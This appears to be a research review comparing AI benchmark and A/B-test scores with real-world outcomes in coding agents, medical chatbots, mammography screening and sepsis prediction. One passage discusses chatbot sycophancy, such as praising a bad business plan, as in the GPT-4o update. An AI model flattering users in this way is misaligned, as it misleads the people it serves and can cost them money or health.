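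Companies have more data than they have published. In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) used 196 experiments from the delivery company DoorDash, with results up to day 55, to test a new forecasting method. They write that such collections are common at large platforms, but they don't report how often an effect changed sign. If a few companies published that figure, we would learn more about reversals than from another collection of striking examples.

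User-level experiments can also miss how other people respond. If Facebook removes its clickbait filters for a small group of users, publishers have little reason to write more clickbait. Publishers probably would write more if it removed the filters for everybody, so the harm could be greater than in the experiment.

### Activity and benefit to users

Even two years of perfect activity data would show only how much people use a service, not how much good it does them. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) is a rare study that tried to measure the benefit. It compared Facebook users who saw adverts in their news feed with a group who had seen none for years. Collis says in the paper that the researchers "stumbled upon" this group, which Facebook had kept as a holdout for its own tests. They estimated how much Facebook was worth to users by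 offering them a real incentive to deactivate their accounts. Among 53,083 users, they found no significant difference in that value between the two groups.

So adverts may make people use a service less, as at Pandora, without making it noticeably less valuable to them. But the study sampled current users, so it would have missed anyone who had already left Facebook because of the adverts. Four of the study's seven authors worked at Meta.

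Surveys measure benefit more directly, but product changes rarely move the answers much. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people after withholding a major change to its feed from some users for six months, and found no difference in general well-being between users with and without the change. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes usually move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations. To detect an effect of 0.01 standard deviations, a company would need about 160,000 answers in each group. Narrower questions are more likely to detect a change. When Instagram hid the number of likes, 2% fewer people reported comparing themselves unfavourably with others, though general well-being didn't change.

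### Chatbots and agents

Sigerson and colleagues give no results for chatbots, so any comparison has to rest on how similar the products are.

Search is probably the closest parallel, because people bring questions to both search engines and chatbots. If a chatbot's answers get worse, its users may at first send more messages, as Bing's users did, while they rephrase their requests. They may then keep using the chatbot for easy tasks and take the hard ones elsewhere. The chatbot's success rate would recover even though its answers hadn't improved. A company could look for this by tracking how often users repeat a request and whether their requests are getting easier.

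The Netflix result probably applies better to small adjustments, such as a change in the length of a chatbot's answers, than to a new model. A new model changes every answer, and the workshop's participants listed radical product changes among the cases where early values of the outcome may predict later ones poorly.

Sycophancy is a lot like clickbait, in that people like it at first but may later lose trust in the service. A longer A/B test of the GPT-4o update might therefore have shown users drifting away, but only if they noticed that the chatbot was serving them badly. Facebook's readers could tell when an article had wasted their time, but someone whose chatbot praises a bad business plan may blame the economy when the business fails, and keep using the chatbot. If so, their activity would not fall, and the results of an experiment would be as favourable after two years as after two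 weeks.

The person who suffers from an agent's mistake may not be the one who uses the product. A programmer might accept an agent's code in March, delighted with the time it saved, and a colleague might spend a week in September repairing it. The programmer's usage would look excellent all year, so the company would have to track what happened to the code, rather than the programmer's usage, to find the problem.

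## Automatic scores compared with expert review and everyday requests

A company can find out before September whether an agent's code will cause trouble by showing it to the people responsible for the program and asking whether they would accept it. Researchers have turned this idea into controlled comparisons that keep the AI's work or the task the same and change one feature of the test, such as who judges the work or how much the request explains.

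Most of these comparisons involve programming and start from the SWE-bench family of bug-fixing benchmarks. The model receives the original bug report and the program as it was before the repair, then changes the code. Software runs tests that the model hasn't seen, and the task counts as solved if the code passes. One widely used version, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks.

### The same code with a different judge

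In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a comparison of these automatic tests with human review. Four maintainers (programmers who decide which changes go into a public project) reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers worked on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, which supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The solutions came from four Claude models and GPT-5, all from 2024 or 2025. Of these solutions, 265 had passed the automatic tests. METR included the other 31 to check whether the tests were rejecting good work.

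METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a solution. It never put two solutions to the same problem in one batch, so nobody could compare them side by side. The maintainers reviewed the solutions on GitHub much as they normally would, but without their usual automatic checks and with a few concessions to the models. For example, they ignored missing tests, which a real contributor would usually have to write.

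Maintainers disagree with each other and change their minds, so some rejections are weak evidence that the code is bad. To measure this inconsistency, METR mixed in human-written solutions that the projects had accepted years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 they reviewed. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become 50%.

After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score (standard error 2.7 points), compared with 35 points before it. These figures imply that the tests passed about 58% of the models' solutions, while the maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR's summary is that maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions that pass the tests.

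The adjustment is less certain than METR's standard error suggests, because it depends on only 47 human-written solutions. The true rate of repeat acceptance could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. The adjustment also assumes that a fussy reviewer rejects good AI code as often as good human code. But METR got a similar result with a more forgiving standard, when it asked the maintainers how far each solution had got towards being acceptable and counted 80% of the way as a success. About 85% of the human-written solutions met that standard, and the models' scores still fell to roughly half.

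Some of the rejected solutions worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others, more seriously, didn't fix the reported bug or broke something else. Tests can miss such faults because they check only the cases somebody thought to include. The mix of faults also differed between models. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of the 95 tasks, compared with 51 for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work. On many tasks, it passed tests that the older model had failed, but its code was poor. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved the quality of the code, which the tests don't measure.

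METR also looked at whether the gap is widening. Automatic scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance (standard error 5.5), a difference that chance could fairly easily explain. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster. METR calls the evidence weak, and five models are too few to establish a trend.

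METR's study shows that a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified didn't mean that a model could resolve 60% of bugs to a maintainer's satisfaction. METR says this gap makes it slightly less surprising that AI tools slowed developers down in its early 2025 trial. It also says the study doesn't show a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would read the maintainer's comments and try again. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. Companies have since released much stronger models, which may not have the same 24-point gap.

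### The same task with a shorter request

The bug reports in SWE-bench are also more informative than what most users write. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared them with 718 opening messages programmers sent to coding agents. In 88% of the messages, the programmer only named the problem or the feature they wanted, sometimes adding something like a link. Only 7% of the benchmark descriptions were that sparse, and the rest included details such as how to reproduce the fault or what the program should do instead.

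Kim and colleagues then rewrote benchmark tasks to resemble the real messages. They took 381 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-Bench Pro, choosing ones whose descriptions contained every kind of information they wanted to study. GPT-5.4 sorted the sentences by kind and rephrased them casually, leaving code and error messages unchanged. For the everyday version, they kept the problem statement and dropped nearly everything else. The program to repair and the hidden tests stayed the same. Seven models attempted each version three times, using the same agent software.

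| Model | Solved, original request | Solved, everyday request | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −8.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −8.0 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −5.1 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −5.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −4.0 |

Every model scored lower, with an average drop of 6.4 points, or about 14% of the original score. Scores fell 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 on new features. Six of the seven models also cost slightly more to run, probably because they searched the code for details the request had left out.

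Rewriting requests in a casual tone did not significantly change the scores of the four models that Kim and colleagues tested this way when the rewrite kept all the original information, so the tone did not cause the lower scores. This also suggests that GPT-5.4 hadn't damaged the tasks by rephrasing them. The researchers then removed one kind of information at a time. For bug fixes, leaving out what the program should do instead lowered scores by 8 points on average. Leaving out the steps to reproduce the fault or the details of the user's computer made no consistent difference. For new features, leaving out the reason for wanting the feature had the largest effect, lowering scores by 3.4 points on average, though the effect was clear for only one of the four models.

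Only 5% of the real messages included these most useful details. A user could therefore get better results by adding a sentence such as "it should return an empty list". Kim and colleagues suggest that coding agents could also ask for these details before starting.

Some of the drop may come from the tests rather than the models. For example, if a program crashes when someone opens an empty file, the user might be equally happy to see a clear error message or a blank page, but the hidden tests accept only the behaviour that the original programmers chose. When the shorter request leaves out that choice, a model can pick the other option and fail the test. The models also couldn't ask questions during the experiment, and in practice a user who gets the wrong behaviour can say so in the next message. So the 6.4 points may overstate what users lose by writing short requests.

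Kim and colleagues also stress that the models' ranking changed, but most of it stayed the same. DeepSeek V4 Pro remained first, and the bottom three kept their places. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth to second, overtaking Qwen3.7 Plus, which costs about two and a half times as much per task. The two were half a point apart on the everyday requests, which is less than either model's scores typically varied between runs. Kim and colleagues report that the gap between them shifted by a statistically significant 3.7 points, but the scores in their table give a shift of 1.5. A buyer could reasonably conclude that MiMo V2.5 Pro is about as good as Qwen3.7 Plus, but not that it is better.

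The study didn't include the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Stronger models might be better at inferring what a user wants, but the best model in this experiment lost as many points as any other.

### Tests that reject correct work

A benchmark score can also be too low when some of its tasks are broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious based on their instructions, their tests and the models' attempts. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 broken tasks. In a second check, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

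Most types of fault it found make models look worse than they are. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention. For instance, the instructions might ask for a function that removes duplicate entries, while the hidden test requires a particular function name. Other tasks leave out whole requirements that a model couldn't reasonably infer, or point it towards the wrong behaviour.

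But some tests check too little and accept incomplete work. This was the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the AI-assisted review. These tests inflate scores, so the audit doesn't simply mean that models are better than their scores suggest.

Models also seem to have passed some of the broken tasks. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would score only 70%, so the top model must also have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. Tests that check too little could explain part of this. Models may also have guessed the missing details or seen the original repair during training.

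OpenAI has an interest in finding fault with tests that its models fail. It looked closely only at the flagged tasks, so it may have missed faults among the other 445. Its conclusion is still credible, partly because the independent reviews largely agreed and partly because it had to withdraw its own advice to replace SWE-bench Verified with SWE-Bench Pro. It had stopped trusting Verified after an earlier audit. In February 2026, it said that models had seen some of the Verified problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions.

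METR found this problem much less often in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers checked 27 issues and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid solution. With so small a sample, the true rate could still be almost 20%, and the issues came from only three projects. OpenAI and METR may therefore both be right about the tasks they looked at.

Unfair tests matter more as models improve. If one task in ten rejects every correct solution, a model that can solve half of all tasks will score about 45%, and most of its failures will be on tasks it can't solve. A model that can solve every task will score 90%, and unfair tests will cause all of its failures. A company comparing two strong models on such a benchmark may mostly be measuring which one's solutions happen to match the test author's unstated preferences.

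### The 37% figure

These studies found gaps of different sizes, and unfair tests can even push scores in the opposite direction. Yet people often repeat a single figure for AI agents in business, a 37% gap between laboratory and real-world performance. The figure comes from *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehta, 2025), but Mehta didn't measure it and attributes it to research at Amazon's cloud division. The paper cited is *Towards Effective GenAI Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Shu, Das and colleagues, 2024), though Mehta's reference list gives the wrong authors.

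Shu and colleagues tested teams of cooperating agents on 90 scenarios they wrote by hand, and used a language model to judge the conversations. They explain that having people try the system and judge every conversation would be too expensive for rapid development. They compared different arrangements of agents, such as a team and a single agent, but did not test a deployed service. The study therefore can't show how much worse agents perform in deployment, and the 37% doesn't measure that.

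Mehta also writes that a combined score for cost, speed, accuracy, security and reliability predicts "production success" far better than accuracy alone. Fifteen specialists looked at the agents' results and rated how ready the agents seemed for deployment, but the study didn't follow any agent into production.

Mehta did measure how consistently agents succeed. One agent based on GPT-4 solved 72.3% of tasks on a single attempt, but only 58.3% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first covers 300 tasks and the second only 60 of them. Another agent had a higher rate for eight successes in a row (72.8%) than for one (70.3%), which would be impossible on the same tasks. Consistency still matters, because a customer-service agent that handles the same refund correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday can get a decent average score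 and still be unusable.

### Scoring code by maintainers' standards

FrontierCode, a newer benchmark, is designed to include the maintainer's judgement in the score. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, introduced it in June 2026. The benchmark's graders combine hidden tests with criteria that a maintainer has written for each task, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. The criteria cover whether the code works, whether it breaks anything else, and whether it follows the project's style and conventions. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that the benchmark accepts bad solutions much less often than SWE-Bench Pro, with a false positive rate 81% lower.

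Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes the current version, from October. More than 20 maintainers each spent over 40 hours on every task they built. The tasks come from more projects than before and require larger changes. Cognition's reviewers also corrected many of the reference solutions, and in 80% of the tasks the reference solution now differs from the one the project originally accepted. This should make the tests less likely to require the original programmer's incidental choices.

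FrontierCode's instructions also state fewer of the requirements, so the model has to infer some from the request and the existing code. For example, the request may mention a bug in one part of the program when a similar part has the same bug. A thorough programmer would fix both, so a model that fixes only the one mentioned loses marks. Cognition contrasts these instructions with those for a task in another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, which list the cases that the hidden tests cover and specify how much faster the program must run. The short requests in RealSWE also leave requirements unstated, but in FrontierCode the maintainers have decided which of these a model can fairly be expected to infer.

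Scores fell when Cognition moved from version 1.1 to 2.0, and they fell most for the weaker models. Claude Opus 5.5 went from 54.6% to 45.5%, and Kimi K3, an open model, from 44.2% to 17.7%. SWE-2 dropped from third place to sixth among the eight models that Cognition compared. Because Cognition changed the projects, the size of the tasks and the criteria together, the scores don't show which change lowered them. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its newer Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%.

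Opus 5.5's score of 45.5% may differ from the share of its solutions that maintainers would accept. A solution gets zero if it fails any criterion that Cognition treats as essential, and otherwise a weighted share of the marks. Because some solutions that met the essential criteria still lost marks on other points, Opus 5.5 must have met those criteria more than 45.5% of the time. Maintainers also wrote the criteria in advance, so they may have left out faults that a maintainer would notice when reading the code. Researchers could check this with METR's method, by asking blinded maintainers which of a sample of high-scoring and low-scoring solutions they would accept.

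### Judgement tasks and work inside OpenAI

METR has also changed its own benchmark, which measures how long a task can be, in time taken by skilled people, for a model to succeed half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. They also included tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

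To judge how bad the first result is, we would need to know how many human-designed evaluations the same staff would have called useful. Even so, the difference from programming is plausible, because developers can use reinforcement learning to improve a model wherever software can check the answer. This is harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a research project. A high score on tasks that software can check may therefore overstate how well a model handles other tasks.

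OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for how the company's agents perform on its own researchers' work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October the agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

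These figures appear far below METR's, which show public models succeeding half the time on some tasks that take a person 27 hours. But METR's tasks had clear instructions and checkable answers, while OpenAI used work that its staff wanted done. The two organisations also tested different models and made separate estimates of how long the work takes a person. The contrast fits the other evidence that everyday work is harder for agents than benchmark tasks of similar length, but we can't use it to measure how much harder.

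As at the help desk, the overall success rate also depends on the mix of cases, which OpenAI's researchers choose. If they moved from an even split between monitoring tasks and code for running models to three coding tasks for every monitoring task, the rate would fall from 52% to about 39%. It would rise if they stopped handing over the kinds of work that agents usually get wrong. The rise from 23% to 46% is large enough that the agents have very probably improved, but to know by how much, a company would have to compare their success on the same kinds of task.

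## Trials and follow-up studies that measured real outcomes

An AI agent's success rate doesn't show whether people get more done with it than without it. To find out, researchers have to compare work done with and without the AI, using a measure other than the AI's own score, such as the hours a job took or the number of cancers that appeared two years later.

### Programmers who were slower than they thought

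*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks from large public projects, to which they had contributed for five years on average. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

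The outcome was the total time the programmers reported spending on a task, including corrections after another programmer had reviewed the code.

In METR's trial, programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists whom METR asked for predictions expected a 39% reduction, and machine-learning experts expected 38%.

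The programmers were reasonably good at judging time in general. Their predictions had a correlation of about 0.6 with the time the tasks took, so they were mainly wrong about the effect of AI. Screen recordings suggest how this mistake could arise. With AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing prompts, waiting, and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which is easy to confuse with taking less time. The programmers tended to keep using Cursor, so a company that judged the tool by ratings or return visits would have counted it as a success.

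The 19% estimate is less certain than its fame suggests. The raw averages differed by 34%, but random assignment happened to give the AI group slightly harder tasks, and correcting for this removed nearly half of the difference. The confidence interval also comes close to zero. These programmers were unusually hard to help, because they knew their projects very well and those projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large time savings on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

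### The tasks that developers kept back

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original sixteen programmers returned and 47 new ones joined, and together they completed more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI changed the time per task by −18% for the returning programmers (interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone shows that AI saved time. The change from +19% in the first trial to −18% is larger than chance would easily produce, though the ten who returned may not be typical of the original group.

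METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. Anyone who submitted a task had a 50% chance of having to do it without AI. By late 2025, more programmers refused to work on those terms, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they had held some tasks back. One avoided the tasks that would have shown the greatest savings, which AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

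In an invented example, a programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI cuts four of them to half an hour and makes no difference to the other six. Using AI for everything reduces the total from 20 hours to 14, a saving of 30%. But if the programmer keeps three of the four tasks that AI speeds up out of a trial, AI reduces the total for the remaining seven from 14 hours to 12.5, and the trial would measure a saving of only 11%.

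Random assignment can't correct for this, because the programmers made their choice before they were assigned. Some also left tasks unfinished after learning that they had to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people give up on the most tedious tasks, the ones they complete make working without AI look faster than it is.

Other problems could have distorted the result in either direction. Some programmers worked on something else while an agent was running, and then struggled to say how long each task had taken. Some wrote more documentation or tests in one condition than in the other. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to give up their tools. METR says the withheld tasks were a minority, which limits the bias, but it still considers its central estimate a poor guide to the real effect.

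Researchers could instead assign each programmer to work with or without AI for the whole study. Nobody could then withhold individual tasks, but even more of the people who rely on AI would refuse to join. Such trials will therefore get harder to run as the tools improve.

### What workers say about their own productivity

Surveys don't require anyone to stop using AI, so they can include the enthusiasts whom the trial missed. METR surveyed 349 programmers, researchers, founders and other technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI had made them three times as fast. METR also asked in three different ways how much more value they produced with AI, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much.

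Measuring the value of the work is more useful than measuring its speed, because people use AI for things they otherwise wouldn't have bothered to do. A researcher might have it build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project.

A threefold speed-up means a task takes 67% less time, while the favourable end of the trial's interval for returning programmers is a saving of 38%. Some of the difference could be real, since the survey asked about newer tools and about all of a person's work. But participants in the early-2025 trial overestimated their savings by about 40 percentage points, and the survey respondents had no better way to know how long their work would have taken without AI.

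METR found other signs that people had exaggerated their gains. It looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see the published work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI.

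The true benefit probably lies between the trial's estimate and the survey's higher one. AI tools were very likely saving programmers time by early 2026, but nobody has measured how much.

### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

In medicine, a model's own score can differ greatly from what people achieve with it. Bean and colleagues, led from the Oxford Internet Institute, released a randomised trial as a preprint in 2025 and published it in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain (Reuters, 2026). The researchers gave each of 1,298 British adults one scenario and asked what might be wrong and which of five actions to take, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used any source they liked.

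| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | below 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | below 44.2% |

EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?* reports these figures and says that people with a chatbot did no better than the control group. This comparison matters more than the 60-point drop for anyone deciding whether to offer such a chatbot, because people without one would usually use a search engine, not a doctor's written summary.

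Much of the drop probably came from the conversations between people and the models. When tested on their own, the models received a clear description of the case, whereas a member of the public might leave out an important detail. But even with the full description, the models were weak at choosing what to do, which often matters more to a patient than the name of the condition. A company that had tested only whether its model could name the condition would have seen a score of 95% and missed this weakness.

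Doctors don't automatically benefit from a more accurate model either. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The participants in Bean and colleagues' trial were not ill, and their answers had no consequences for their health. Someone with real chest pain can add details that aren't in a script, and has more reason to read the reply carefully. The three models tested are also old now.

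No newer study has repeated the trial with current models, but two studies from 2026 address parts of the question. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models similar to those in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude ask for the details missing from a patient's vague opening message. One scripted patient began with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" and only later mentioned diabetes and a skipped insulin injection, which would make the same symptoms an emergency.

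In 9 of 12 conversations, the model's first reply included advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. When the researchers added a short instruction to ask first, none of the 12 first replies included such advice. But the models didn't always ask the right questions. In the vomiting case, only one of the three immediately asked about chronic illness or medication. The study used scripts in place of real patients and covered only four cases, so it shows how the models behave but not what would have happened to real patients.

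In *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users with real symptoms to one of five chatbots. One let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do, and the other four asked for more information before settling on a diagnosis. The researchers later compared each chatbot's list of five possible diagnoses with the diagnosis participants said a doctor had given them. The four interviewing chatbots were on average about 28% more accurate than the one that let users lead. Clinicians who read the same conversations were less accurate than the chatbots.

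This is better evidence than a score on written cases, and it supports the idea that a chatbot can recover much of the lost accuracy by asking questions. But only 1,228 participants, fewer than one in ten, reported a doctor's diagnosis. Some reported it at the start of the study, so they may have described their symptoms in the doctor's terms. The study also didn't measure whether anyone made better decisions. A person can see the correct diagnosis in a list of five and still stay at home when they should see a doctor.

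Google also ran a trial in which it offered 5,960 adults chatbots to help them prepare for a doctor's appointment. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reports that users of the specialised versions more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. They answered immediately after the chat, before they could know whether the preparation had helped. Given METR's findings with programmers, there is little reason to assume that they judged its value correctly.

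### Breast cancers between screenings

Longer follow-up in a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening largely supported the early result. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, an AI system marked suspicious areas and scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest.

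The quick measure was the number of cancers found at screening. It is useful but ambiguous, because some of the additional cancers may grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Finding these is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to unnecessary treatment. A system could also find more slow-growing cancers while missing more fast-growing ones.

An interval cancer is a breast cancer diagnosed after a screening that found nothing and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is scheduled. These cancers have usually grown quickly or were visible on the mammogram. If the AI had made radiologists miss dangerous cancers more often, more interval cancers would have followed. The researchers had to wait about two years for each woman to count them. *The Lancet* published the result in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing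 AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| Cancers per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening, first 80,033 women | 6.1 | 5.1 | 1.2 (1.0–1.5) |
| Found at screening, all women | 6.4 | 5.0 | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |

The ratio of 0.88 means that interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant because interval cancers are rare. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to roughly 82 cases with AI and 93 without. If AI made no difference, chance would still typically make two counts of this size differ by about 13, which is more than the actual difference of 11. By the rule of thumb for A/B tests, reliably detecting a 12% reduction would have required about 600,000 women in each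 group, eleven times as many as the trial had.

The researchers designed the trial to show that AI was not much worse, and decided in advance to accept an increase in interval cancers of up to 20%. The confidence interval rules out an increase of more than 18%, so AI narrowly met that limit. Radiologists also had 44% fewer readings to do. The trial therefore supports the claim that AI can replace much of the second reading without a large rise in missed cancers, but it doesn't establish that AI prevents interval cancers.

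In the trial, sensitivity, the share of cancers found at screening rather than between screenings, rose significantly from 73.8% to 80.5%. But sensitivity goes up whenever screening finds more cancers, including harmless ones. It would have risen to about 78% even if the number of cancers appearing between screenings hadn't fallen. For every seven additional cancers found at screening, only about one fewer appeared between screenings. Some of the other six would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused symptoms. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so the effect on both is still unknown.

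The results also come from an older version of the AI. The trial used Transpara 1.7, and the maker has since released version 2.1. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the two on past mammograms. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For women who later had an interval cancer, the share stayed about the same (44.5%, compared with 45.0%). The comparison is weaker evidence than a trial, because radiologists did not use the new scores to make decisions, but it gives no reason to expect fewer interval cancers from the upgrade.

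Some effects of medical AI might appear only after years of routine use. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, AI assistance during colonoscopy raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) from 40.4% to 54.8%. In another study, doctors who had got used to such a system found adenomas in 22.4% of patients when they worked without it, down from 28.4% before they started using AI. Other things may have changed between the two periods, so the drop doesn't prove that the doctors lost skill. But an ordinary comparison of doctors with and without AI could not detect such a loss. The loss would make the AI look more valuable, because the doctors without it would be doing worse than they used to.

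### A sepsis alarm that came after the doctor's suspicion

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can quickly damage organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which makes hospital records software, sells a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis from those records. Hundreds of American hospitals were using it by 2021, when Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked it against nearly 40,000 hospital stays.

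Researchers often score such a model by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would achieve 0.5. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* adds that the model identified only 33% of the patients with sepsis and only 12% of its alarms were correct.

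The two figures differed largely because the two sides defined the start of sepsis differently. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic defined it as the moment a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Wong and colleagues used a definition closer to the official one, and they didn't credit the model with alarms that came after a doctor had acted.

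Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders a blood test and antibiotics. The model's score rises at 12:15, partly because the records now show those orders, and the patient meets the formal criteria at 3:00. The model would be credited with predicting sepsis nearly three hours early, even though its score gave the doctor no new information.

A later study at the same university measured how much this matters. Using predictions from the whole hospital stay, the model correctly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, according to HealthITAnalytics. The figure fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, which tests for infection in the blood. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) also reports the 53% figure. The model was nearly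 useless when a warning would have helped most, even though the patients and records were the same.

Epic has since replaced the model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes version 2, which came out in November 2022. Each hospital trains it on its own patients, and it identifies sepsis by a standard clinical definition instead of by the doctor's intervention. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2026 study of 227,091 hospital stays at four American health systems, found that version 2 had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. That is a large improvement, but the study also found many false alarms and big differences between hospitals. Version 2 still uses records of medication and procedures, so hospitals should check how well it predicts sepsis before a doctor suspects it.

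The problem with version 1 also appeared outside Michigan. Researchers at Northwell Health, a hospital group in New York, combined 22 outside evaluations of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients. They found an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, TechTarget reports. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's tools generally performed worse in these evaluations than in the company's own figures. Most of the evidence concerned the older versions.

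### When the warning changes the outcome

A sepsis alarm is supposed to make doctors act, and if they do, the hospital can't see what would have happened without the alarm. Suppose a model raises the alarm for 100 patients, 40 of whom would go into septic shock without treatment. The staff treat all 100 promptly and prevent 30 of the 40 cases. The records show that only 10 patients went into shock, so 90 of the alarms look false. An alarm that flagged patients with a 10% risk of shock, without helping any of them, would leave the same records.

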